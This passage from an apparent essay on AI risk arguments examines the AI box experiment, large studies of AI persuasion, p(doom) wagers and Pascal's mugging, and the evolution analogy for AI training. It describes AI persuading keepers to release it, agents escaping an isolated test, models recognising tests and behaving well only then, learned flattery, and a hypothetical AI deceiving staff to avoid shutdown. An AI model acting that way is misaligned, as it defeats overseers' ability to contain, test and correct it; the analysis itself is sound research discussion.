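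The games show only that humans sometimes fail to keep a human player in the box, and they sometimes succeed, as they did in Yudkowsky's two losses. This doesn't support the stronger conclusion, which some people draw, that isolation is useless. Yudkowsky came close to that conclusion in another message in July 2002, where he wrote that proposals for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, would be "moot" if someone could clearly demonstrate that humans can't keep the AI in.

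Imperfect precautions can still be worth having, as seatbelts are even though they don't save everyone. The keeper who lost Yudkowsky's third game went on supporting isolation where it makes sense. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control an AI that acts only by answering questions. It concludes that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges, but not that the approach can't help.

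One commenter on Datawitch's post suggested that prisoners and guards play the same game a million times a day, and that the prisoners almost always lose. Another replied with examples of real escapes, but a prison with occasional escapes still keeps most prisoners in. The comparison is useful because the verdict becomes more reassuring when a prisoner replaces the AI. It leaves out the AI's superior intelligence, which is the whole reason for Yudkowsky's worry, but includes the colleagues and locked doors that his rules remove.

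The other comment compared isolation to fire safety. Builders put electrical junctions in boxes, divide large buildings into concrete compartments and leave gaps between them, because they assume that some fires will start. A laboratory could likewise plan for its keeper to fail.

### What large experiments have found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured AI persuasion on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Each person rated their agreement with a position, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation that typically lasted about nine minutes. People who talked to the most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved 11.8 points further towards its assigned position than a control group did. In one experiment, 36% to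 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, which doesn't suggest that a keeper will soon be unable to refuse. Differences in later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

These experiments didn't compare AI with highly skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Ordinary people who tried to persuade others shifted opinion by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament shifted it by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and researching them in advance.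 AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour coaching sessions, they shifted opinion by 9.7 points, still about four points less than AI.

The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers made it write short replies at human speed. A laboratory could therefore probably make a keeper's job easier by limiting how much its AI can write and how quickly, though even with these limits the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

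These results strengthen one step in Yudkowsky's reasoning. When he used a human to stand in for the AI in 2002, he had to assume that a future AI would be at least as persuasive as a human. There is now evidence for that assumption, at least for text conversations about politics.

However, most of these figures measure opinions, and releasing an AI is an action. In another of the 2026 experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which covers 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, found that AI could also get people to sign real petitions, but that its effect on their attitudes didn't predict its effect on their actions. A 12-point shift in opinion is therefore weak evidence of how likely a keeper is to release an AI.

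A keeper would also know that they were talking to an AI and have reason to distrust it. Knowing that it is an AI may not make them harder to persuade. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written messages about policies moved readers by 9.7 points on average, and that readers who were told AI wrote the message were not significantly harder to persuade. Distrust may protect the keeper more, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were harder to persuade when they thought the AI was biased.

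An AI also doesn't necessarily become more persuasive the longer someone uses it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared eight weeks of covert persuasion about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, with a single open conversation about it. The researchers estimated that the covert persuasion would change the vote on a proposal by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and that the open conversation would change it by 21 points. An AI that spends months with its keeper may therefore gain little from subtle hints, although it could also have many open conversations.

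None of these experiments closely resembles a test of a trained keeper. The participants were members of the public who had little to lose by changing their minds, and they hadn't prepared to resist. Many of them may not have felt strongly about the issue. In the 2026 comparison with debaters, 48% of the people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, but opposing a policy in a survey is very different from having a duty to refuse. An average can also hide how the most easily persuaded keeper would behave, which is what matters most to a laboratory.

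Weak evidence suggests that knowledge helps people resist AI persuasion. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. But this lead compares AI with humans, so it doesn't show how well the people who knew more resisted AI. To test the keeper directly, researchers would need to recruit trained people, give them a serious reason to refuse, let some of them work in teams and publish every result.

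### AI systems outside the box

The argument over the keeper matters less if nobody seals the AI in. Companies now connect their AI systems to the internet and give them tools to search the web, send messages and run programs. Datawitch observed that OpenAI and Google had given their models internet access within months of launching them. Premise 1 is false for such systems, because they can affect the world without going through a keeper. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published an investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was carried out by OpenAI agents that had got out of a supposedly isolated test without persuading any keeper to release them.

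The incident was a failure of isolation, but not the kind the AI box describes, so by the mechanism test it doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's scenario. It also means a laboratory could train its keepers perfectly and still have an AI escape.

People still make decisions like the keeper's. A commenter on Datawitch's post points out that employees at AI companies read what a new model writes before they approve its release, and suggests that many of them are too confident that it couldn't fool them. These employees have large advantages over the keeper in Yudkowsky's game because they can consult colleagues, take more than two hours and, most importantly, run their own tests. But testing would help them much less if a model could recognise a test and behave well only until it was over, since the model would then be supplying its own test results, as the AI does in the game.

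## Wagers: Pascal's mugging and the plane that may crash

Even a keeper who thinks an escape is unlikely may refuse to run a dangerous AI, because so much is at stake. Two well-known thought experiments are about how far high stakes can justify such a choice. Critics use Pascal's mugging to dismiss concern about AI, and campaigners use a plane that may crash to justify that concern.

### Small chances of enormous payoffs

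The standard way to compare risky choices is by their expected value. For each choice, multiply the value (v) of every possible outcome by its probability (p), then add up the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Suppose a $2 lottery ticket has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $5,000. The average ticket pays $5, so buying one has an expected value of $3. Someone who bought ten thousand of them would probably make a large profit. Choosing by expected value is harder to defend for a bet that somebody can make only once and will almost certainly lose.

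In the seventeenth century the mathematician Blaise Pascal applied this reasoning to religion. He argued that believers gain eternal happiness, which has infinite value, if God exists, and lose only a little if he doesn't. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so belief has the higher expected value however unlikely God is. A common objection is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Disbelief then has infinite expected value too, so the calculation favours neither side.

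Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) avoids this answer by making the stakes finite. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and the known universe doesn't have enough atoms to write it in ordinary digits. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far bigger still.

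The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the expected value of paying depends on how improbable the stranger's claim is. On one influential theory, a claim becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer. Suppose each extra symbol makes a claim a thousand times less probable. Adding an arrow then divides the probability by a thousand but multiplies the number of people by vastly more, so a mugger who adds enough arrows can always make paying look worthwhile.

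Most people would laugh and walk away. Yudkowsky worried that if an AI followed the rule literally, remote possibilities like this one would dominate everything it did.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. The mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers to pay Pascal ten times the contents of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger would keep his word. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, which would be a good bet if the chance stayed the same. Pascal replies that the chance is now lower, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

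Then the mugger claims to have magic powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however generous, and Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Only now does the mugger name the reward, which is 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days.

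Pascal can find no mistake in this and hands over the wallet. He could have refused to assign the same probability to every possible promise. Yudkowsky later objected that Bostrom's numbers are too small to cause the original problem, because one can reasonably put the chance that a stranger has such powers below one in 10¹⁸.

There are several ways to resist the original mugger, but each has a drawback. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that the stranger was just as likely to kill people because you paid, so the two probabilities cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance. If the probabilities differ at all, multiplying the difference by 3↑↑↑↑3 gives an enormous number.

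Another solution is to ignore probabilities below some limit. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled limit but acknowledges that some arbitrariness remains. A third solution is to cap how much any outcome can matter, but then saving more people adds almost no value once the total is near the cap. Yudkowsky also considered treating claims that involve enormous amounts of computation as less probable. But that would count against ordinary astronomy, since simulating lights on a painted backdrop takes less computation than simulating real galaxies.

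### Is concern about AI a mugging?

People who ask for help with AI risk can sound like the mugger, because they ask for money or a whole career in return for a small chance of saving an enormous number of lives. Some arguments for preventing extinction do depend on huge numbers. In one of Bostrom's calculations, so many people might live in the future that cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth more than billions of present lives.

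The usual reply is that p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, isn't tiny. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Yudkowsky rejects appeals to tiny chances of preventing extinction and regrets coining the term "Pascal's mugging" because people now use it for almost any request with high stakes.

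In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that both sides are using the wrong probability. In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that he can do this is one in a bajillion, but he points out that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object that this is a Pascal's mugging, he replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

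The high chance of hell is clearly no reason to hand over the wallet. If p₀ is the probability of catastrophe when you do nothing and p₁ is the probability when you act, then

value of acting = (p₀ − p₁) × harm prevented − cost.

In the story, p₀ is 50%, but p₁ is almost exactly 50% too. p(doom) is p₀, and a high p₀ only leaves more room for a reduction, without showing that anyone can reduce it.

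Thornley's story does well on the substitution test. One reader replaced God's coin with an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth, and the stranger's offer was no more convincing. Another reader defended the usual reply by pointing out that people often give it when discussing what governments should do, and so assume that a government could do something about a large risk. Thornley agreed that the assumption is reasonable for governments, but thought it much too doubtful to leave unstated when the question is what one person should do.

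Thornley does think that one person's chance of preventing catastrophe is high enough to matter, because the outcome is still undecided and almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. The chain of acquaintances is weak support, because if each of four people had a 10% chance of passing a message on, it would arrive one time in 10,000. Even then, the message would have to change a decision, and that decision would have to change the outcome.

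### One in a million

Some invented figures make the question easier to think about. Suppose p(doom) is 10%, and 10,000 people who work on AI safety lower it to 9%. If they share the credit equally, each person lowers it by

0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

With about eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 8,000 lives on average. The calculation counts only people alive today and involves no magic, so the stakes can't be raised whenever someone questions the probability, as the mugger's can.

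Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that people routinely take precautions against risks as small as one in a million, and nobody calls this Pascal's mugging. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and fewer than one flight in a million has a fatal crash caused by engine failure. Pilots still practise for engine failures that most of them will never see. Engineers inspect buildings although perhaps one in a million collapses each year, and astronomers look for asteroids big enough to destroy civilisation although the chance of a collision is at most about one in a million per century.

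These figures give the size of a risk, but Thornley cares about the probability that a single action prevents the disaster. A pilot who skips one training session makes a crash only slightly more likely, so the chance that a single session prevents one is far below one in a million. People approve of the training anyway, which helps Lewis's case.

Voting is a closer match. In an election with ten million voters, one vote has between a one-in-ten-million and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, and many people still think it worth casting. But they may vote out of duty rather than for the chance of deciding the result.

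Lewis's best example is crossing the road. On rough figures for Britain, crossing once without looking adds about an eight-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Anyone who ignored risks of that size would never look. But someone who crossed once a day for 80 years without looking would have about a one-in-five chance of serious injury. So it is a mistake to divide a sensible precaution into tiny parts and reject each part for being tiny. Likewise, if it makes sense for 10,000 people to work on AI safety to lower the risk by a percentage point, the small size of each person's share can't be a reason for all of them not to do the work.

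Dividing the total reduction equally gives only the average contribution, but someone deciding whether to join needs to know how much one more person would add. If the total reduction grows with the square root of the number of people, the last person to join contributes half the average, or one in two million. People who join earlier may add far more. When the field had about 25 people, one defender of the work estimated that each member of a new team of five would have about a six-in-100,000 chance of making the difference.

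The most important difference from engines and roads is the evidence. Investigators have counted engine failures, but nobody has counted the catastrophes that AI safety researchers prevented. One reader of Lewis's essay suggested that a small probability is suspicious if little evidence supports it, however small it is. A one-in-a-trillion chance could deserve attention if it came from careful observation of asteroids. The one-in-a-million figure for AI combines a guess about p(doom) with a guess about the field's success, and it could easily be a thousand times too high. One person's work would then save eight lives on average, which might still be worth a career, but the lower estimate would be no more trustworthy than the first.

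### The chance of making things worse

Looking both ways hardly ever causes an accident, but the effects of AI safety work are harder to predict. One reader objected that the mugger in Thornley's story, by contrast, can only help or do nothing. People in the field disagree about which well-regarded projects raise the risk. For example, a technique that makes AI more obedient might help companies sell more powerful systems sooner. Thornley accepted that anyone entering the field should consider the chance of causing a catastrophe as well as the chance of preventing one.

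Suppose there is a 60% chance that the field lowers p(doom) by one percentage point and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, and each person's share falls from one in a million to one in five million. If the odds are even, the expected benefit is zero. If harm is more likely than help, the expected harm grows with the number of lives at stake.

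The table applies the same odds to a person, the field and a government whose policies might halve the risk. It shows the average number of lives each would save, assuming the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people.

| Who acts | Assumed fall in p(doom) | Lives saved on average | With a 40% chance of an equal rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | One in a million | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| A field of 10,000 | 1 percentage point | 80 million | 16 million |
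| A government | 5 percentage points | 400 million | 80 million |

The mugging comparison doesn't fit the government, because a one in 20 chance isn't remote. A minister can reasonably doubt that the policy would work, or think it would cost too much, but those objections apply to ordinary policies too. The comparison doesn't fit the field either, unless the field's whole effort has almost no chance of success, in which case the comparison fits everyone who joins.

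A person has to consider other uses of the same time or money. One critic imagined spending $10 billion to reduce the chance of 10 billion deaths by one in 10,000. That would save a million lives on average, at $10,000 each, and the critic concluded that a malaria charity is better value. This is a better argument against funding AI safety than calling it Pascal's mugging, because people who support the funding can respond with better estimates.

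### Half the engineers

People who want AI companies to slow down have a wager of their own. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin published an essay in *The New York Times*. Its opening appears in Lohre's *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future*. They asked readers whether they would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. They wrote that half of the over 700 leading academics and researchers surveyed about AI had given at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similar, and that AI companies were in "a race to put all of humanity on that plane".

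Harris and Raskin used the same comparison in a talk that The Singju Post transcribed. In that version, the statistic was about extinction "from our inability to control AI", which identifies the survey question it came from.

The survey is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 responded. Only 162 of them answered the question of how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. According to Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, 81 of the 162 gave at least 10%.

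Another 149 people were asked about AI causing the same outcomes in any way, and their median was 5%. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause them, yet the question about it got the higher median. Different people answered the two questions, so the difference may be due to chance. AI Impacts also suggests that the extra detail made the outcome seem more likely, as in the Linda experiment.

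Sundin dismisses the figure of one half because 162 people are only 4% of those whom AI Impacts contacted. This criticism is partly unfair. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey showed each question to a random fraction of participants so that it could include more questions, and that nearly everyone in the 2023 survey answered the questions they saw. The overall response rate in 2022 was 17%. But Sundin is right that the essay gave the wrong number of people, and a sample of 162 leaves a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The participants had also published at academic conferences, but had not necessarily built AI systems, as the engineers in the analogy built the plane.

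A larger survey in 2023 produced almost the same result. Of the 2,778 researchers who took part, 661 answered the question about control, and 51% of those gave a probability of at least 10% (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The other two questions about extinction, one of which asked only about the next 100 years, each had a median answer of 5%. Only about 15% of the people contacted took part, and those most worried about AI may have been more willing to respond. However, participants who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

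Other groups give very different numbers. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers at a meeting on threats to humanity's survival gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100. People usually attend such meetings because they are already worried about these threats.

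O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided probabilities in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, which analysed their 2024 survey of 4,260 researchers. They found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Asked for their biggest worry about AI, only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence. That doesn't contradict the earlier surveys, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud that is already happening. But it makes the comparison to engineers warning a plane's passengers less convincing.

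### What the 10% means

An aircraft engineer who gives a plane a 10% chance of crashing must know of a terrible fault. Crashes are rare, investigators study each one, and engineers have records of how often parts fail. Researchers have no such records for AI that nobody has built. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes the view that people who state a p(doom) are only giving their gut feeling. A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that most researchers had a settled estimate before they took the survey.

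The wording of a question can also change the answers. AI Impacts mentions an experiment in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than their earlier ones. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies that as far as she knows researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than people who haven't. She accepts that the survey answers are rough and often inconsistent, but thinks they are useful because they show that many researchers aren't confident AI will be safe.

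Sundin's more basic objection is that in 2023 there was no plane, and nobody had a design for one. Asking researchers about superintelligent AI was like asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the dangers of a jumbo jet. The objection is weaker now, because AI can do much more on its own and helps develop its successors. Researchers now build systems closer to superintelligent AI, though they still haven't built it.

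Being unsure whether a plane is safe is also a good reason not to board it. If the 10% expresses ignorance, researchers may be able to improve the estimate by waiting and running tests. That makes delay more attractive than it would be if the risk were a fair lottery whose odds were already known.

The exact number hardly affects the passenger's decision. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, one flight in 263 would crash, and nobody would board that plane either. The passenger refuses easily because there is a safer plane or the trip can wait.

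### Staying at the gate

Someone with a fatal illness might accept an operation with a 10% chance of killing them. The risk is the same as on the plane, but the patient is in danger without the operation and may gain decades of life from it. Comparing AI to the operation instead of the plane can therefore reverse the verdict, so the plane comparison needs a premise about what happens if people don't build the AI.

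Survey participants also expected benefits. In 2022, they gave an average probability of 24% to an extremely good long-run outcome from very advanced AI and 14% to an extremely bad one. If those were the only outcomes that mattered, going ahead would have a positive expected value unless the bad outcome was more than about 1.7 times (24/14) as bad as the good one was good. Many people would say extinction is much worse than that.

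Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) mentions curing cancer and dealing with climate change, but says that no benefit matters "if our dystopia is bad enough". As a claim about expected value, this has the same problem as Pascal's wager. If the harm is finite, a large enough benefit can outweigh it, and if it is infinite, even the smallest risk of it rules out every project. A more modest argument is that people could have most of the benefits later, after making AI safer, although those who die of cancer in the meantime would lose by waiting.

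The passenger can also refuse to fly, whereas nobody can avoid the consequences of AI by refusing to use it. The essay acknowledged this when it described companies putting all of humanity on the plane. This strengthens the moral complaint, because most of the people at risk never agreed to the trip, but it also means that the question "would you board?" gives those people no useful advice. Even if one company stops developing AI, its competitors may continue and put everyone at risk anyway. As in Thornley's story, the company's decision should depend on how much stopping would change the risk, which could be very little even if p(doom) is high.

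The people who gave the estimates didn't agree that the plane should stay on the ground. In the 2023 survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. But when asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower, 39% faster and 27% the current speed. Perhaps some of them didn't take their own probabilities seriously, or thought the benefits were worth the risk.

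Defenders of the comparison can now point to warnings from inside the companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tries to make AI do what people intend, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Axios compared this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This version adds a time frame and a warning from someone who works for the manufacturer, but it relies on one person's estimate. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes a related point from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, that even the heads of the competing companies have said whoever wins the race may well cause human extinction.

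The Center for Humane Technology wants the makers of AI to bear the burden of proof, and a comparison with the regulator who decides whether a plane may carry passengers would express this better. The regulator can keep a plane on the ground because the manufacturer hasn't shown that it is safe, without knowing that it has a 10% chance of crashing. It would be strange to hold AI companies to a lower standard than aircraft manufacturers because their estimates are less reliable. However, the regulator can apply the rule to every aircraft manufacturer, whereas applying it to every AI company would require an agreement between the governments of the main countries that build AI.

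## Human evolution as a model of AI training

The survey question behind the plane comparison asked about people failing to control advanced AI. One reason some people expect them to fail is a comparison with human evolution:

1. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who reproduced most successfully.
2. Humans pursue other things, sometimes at the expense of reproduction.
3. Developers train AI by a process that resembles natural selection.
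4. Therefore a trained AI will pursue things its developers didn't intend.

Reproductive success here means inclusive genetic fitness, which is how much an individual spreads its genes by having offspring and by helping relatives who share them. Few people plan their lives around it. People enjoy sex but use contraception, and they eat food that makes them ill.

### Hungry apes and hoarding squirrels

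Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares gave an influential version of the comparison in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't have done either for the sake of their genes, because they couldn't reason about genes. Their human descendants eventually could, but they didn't start eating and having sex for their genes' sake, and they invented condoms.

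Soares is mainly interested in when the mismatch appears. He expects some future AI to become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, far beyond anything in its training. He calls this point the "sharp left turn", and expects the AI's abilities to carry over to the new situations but not its good behaviour. He thinks the abilities will carry over because many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. For example, an AI needs the same physics whether its goal is to make squiggles or to make people happy. He thinks nothing similar pulls an AI towards the goals we want.

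He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI systems to let certain characters remove them from video games, to avoid strip-mining in *Minecraft* and to give correct answers to moral questions. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable and starts trying to avoid shutdown, deceiving the staff if necessary.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also relies on evolution. Its online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains the idea with squirrels. Squirrels that felt a slight urge to hide nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so the urge spread. A squirrel could in theory hide nuts because it planned to have descendants, but that would take a much more sophisticated brain, and its ancestors had to survive many winters without one. Our taste for sugar has a similar history.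 It led our ancestors to nourishing food and now leads us to junk food.

The supplement suggests that gradient descent also strengthens whatever most easily improves an AI's score. Developers often rewarded chatbots for answers that users liked, and the chatbots seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter. They flattered even users who were losing touch with reality.

In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, the book claims that no way of training an AI would let people predict its mature preferences in practice, and that those preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours.

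### Which part of evolution corresponds to AI training?

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve something through many small changes. Critics of the comparison mostly accept this, but they match the other parts of evolution to AI training differently. These critics include Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, and Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, although Byrnes shares much of Soares's worry.

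| In human evolution | Usual counterpart in AI | Counterpart that critics prefer | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Researchers' search for a good network design and training method | Yes |
| Genome | The network's numerical settings | The code that sets up and runs the training | Yes |
| Lifetime learning | Little or nothing, or what the AI learns after training | Gradient descent | Yes |
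| Adult brain | The trained network | The trained network | Mostly agreed |
| Ancestral environment | The training data and tasks | The data for a separate, earlier training run | Yes |

The usual comparison pairs the genome with the network's settings because evolution adjusts one and training adjusts the other. But a genome contains instructions for growing a brain, which then learns for decades, so Byrnes instead pairs the genome with the code a programmer writes to train an AI to play *Pac-Man*. A person's lifetime learning corresponds to running that code, and the adult corresponds to the AI that can play the game. Evolution corresponds at most to researchers using an automated search to try out a few design choices.

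If Byrnes's pairing is right, human evolution shows that it is hard to give a mind a particular goal by choosing only its design and learning method. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that conclusion but replies that nobody is trying to make AI safe that way, since developers also choose what the AI learns from.

### One training run or two

Pope objects to the common analogy in which humans were trained in the ancestral environment and misbehave in the modern world, because no individual moved from one to the other. Someone who loves ice cream grew up where it was available, tasted it and found it rewarding. A hunter-gatherer who died 50,000 years ago had a similar brain but learned from entirely different experiences.

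In AI terms, this is like training one system on data A and a fresh copy on data B. Nobody would be surprised if the two behaved differently. The worry about AI concerns a single system that developers train on A and then use on B, and Pope thinks the human case isn't an example of that.

Pope also attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments over a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. In other animals, death wipes out what each generation has learned. Humans pass some of it on through culture, and if only one ten-thousandth survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers don't discard a billion steps of learning for every step they keep, so AI training can't gain a similar speedup by starting to retain lost learning.

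Pope concludes that we shouldn't use evolution to forecast AI, even as an illustration. He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars sometimes explode, but that isn't evidence about whether other manufacturers' cars will.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He doesn't find it comforting that modern humans are a fresh training run, because it means what a mind ends up valuing depends heavily on the details of its training, and AI companies will keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods. He adds that if the landmine company had built the world's best cars and dominated the market, we would have learned something important about whether to trust car companies.

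Mowshowitz's main argument is that human history must be at least a slightly bad sign for AI, because we would surely have taken the opposite history as a good sign. In that opposite history, civilisation develops gradually over millions of years, and people consciously try to maximise their genetic fitness.

This is correct as a point about probability, but the evidence may be very weak. If a genome could hardly have produced anything except creatures with a mixture of other desires, the human outcome might have had a 99% chance in a world where AI alignment is hard and a 95% chance in one where it is easy. Observing that outcome would then multiply the odds that alignment is hard by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which would move someone from 50% to about 51%. Pope's title overstates the case, since this is still some evidence. But Mowshowitz's argument depends on the human outcome having been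 much less likely in a world where alignment is easy, and the limits of the genome are a reason to doubt that.

Those limits don't affect Pope's explanation of the sudden rise in human abilities, but the explanation has a separate problem. Pope attributes the rise to humans teaching other humans, and Mowshowitz thinks AI systems that help train other AI systems would closely match that process. Pope accepts that AI could improve very quickly once it contributes to AI research, though he expects this to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to manage.

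### What a genome can specify

The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most about six billion bits. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If each connection stored only one bit, the brain would still hold more than 15,000 times as much as the genome.

Barnett and colleagues see a decisive difference between natural selection and gradient descent. Natural selection can influence a person's motives only through the genome, which contains nothing the person learns during life, whereas gradient descent can adjust every setting in a network. They compare natural selection to training a program that then trains a network. It would not be surprising if that network's quirks were hard to predict from the original goal, but this would be little evidence about how well developers can predict a network they train directly.

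Nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection had no such concept in the brain to attach a desire to. Language models, by contrast, learn a huge number of human concepts from text. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, points out that Claude Opus 4.5 can give an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness and list what people would want from an ideal companion animal. Developers can try to connect concepts like these to the model's behaviour. The essay acknowledges that a model may understand what its developers want without being motivated by it.

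Natural selection couldn't have discouraged a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. In *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope contrasts this with AI developers, who can penalise behaviour they don't want. That is a real advantage, but developers can only penalise behaviour they have seen or thought of, and the AI equivalent of ice cream may be something nobody has invented yet.

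*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir, makes many of the same points. Simplicia argues that natural selection provided very little feedback, only which genes spread, while developers can give an AI billions of examples of what to do, which leaves much less room for strange motives. Doomimir replies that of course the resulting AI seems good, because the developers selected it for seeming good to them.

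More feedback helps only if it separates the goal that developers want from the goals they don't. Suppose a million training examples all reward answers that are both helpful and pleasing to the user. A model that aims to help and a model that aims to please could both get every example right. The error would be at its minimum for both, so the gradient would be zero and gradient descent would change neither model. Gradient descent can adjust every setting in a model, but that doesn't help here because nothing in the data favours one adjustment over another.

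The remedy is to add examples in which the two goals require different answers, such as one where a user hopes for praise for a terrible poem. Unlike natural selection, developers can do this on purpose, as long as they know which wrong goals to look for.

### Children and dogs

Barnett and colleagues suggest replacing evolution with human learning as the model, since learning, like AI training, adjusts the connections in the brain that produce behaviour. If a child grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, we can predict very reliably that the child will come to think so too. They offer this as a case where you do get what you train for, in answer to the book's chapter on evolution, "You Don't Get What You Train For".

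This comparison does better than evolution on the mechanism test, but the moneylending example is as selective as the example of the friendly retriever. Christian Europe condemned lending at interest for centuries, then largely came to accept it as trade grew and people found new reasons to borrow. An upbringing can predict someone's values very well in the society they grew up in but much less well after a large change, which is the situation that worries Soares.

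Children also don't start as blank slates. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* notes that the human brain often rewards cruelty, cheating and lying, and parents can't alter what their child finds rewarding. AI developers choose the rewards themselves. In that respect they are more like dog breeders than parents, since breeders decide which dogs have puppies and what environment the dogs live in. Breeding gave dogs smaller adrenal glands and lower stress hormone levels than wolves, along with a strong hormonal response to human faces.

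The essay presents dogs as a fairly encouraging example, but it questions whether a superintelligent dog would be safe, since such dogs might replace us with better owners who had more time to play. Breeding also produces surprises. Doomimir mentions that when researchers selected insects for small populations, the insects ate larvae instead of having fewer young. He also mentions hens selected for laying the most eggs in a shared coop, which bullied their neighbours into laying fewer. Simplicia says that a breeder who had thought carefully about the selection pressure wouldn't have been surprised.

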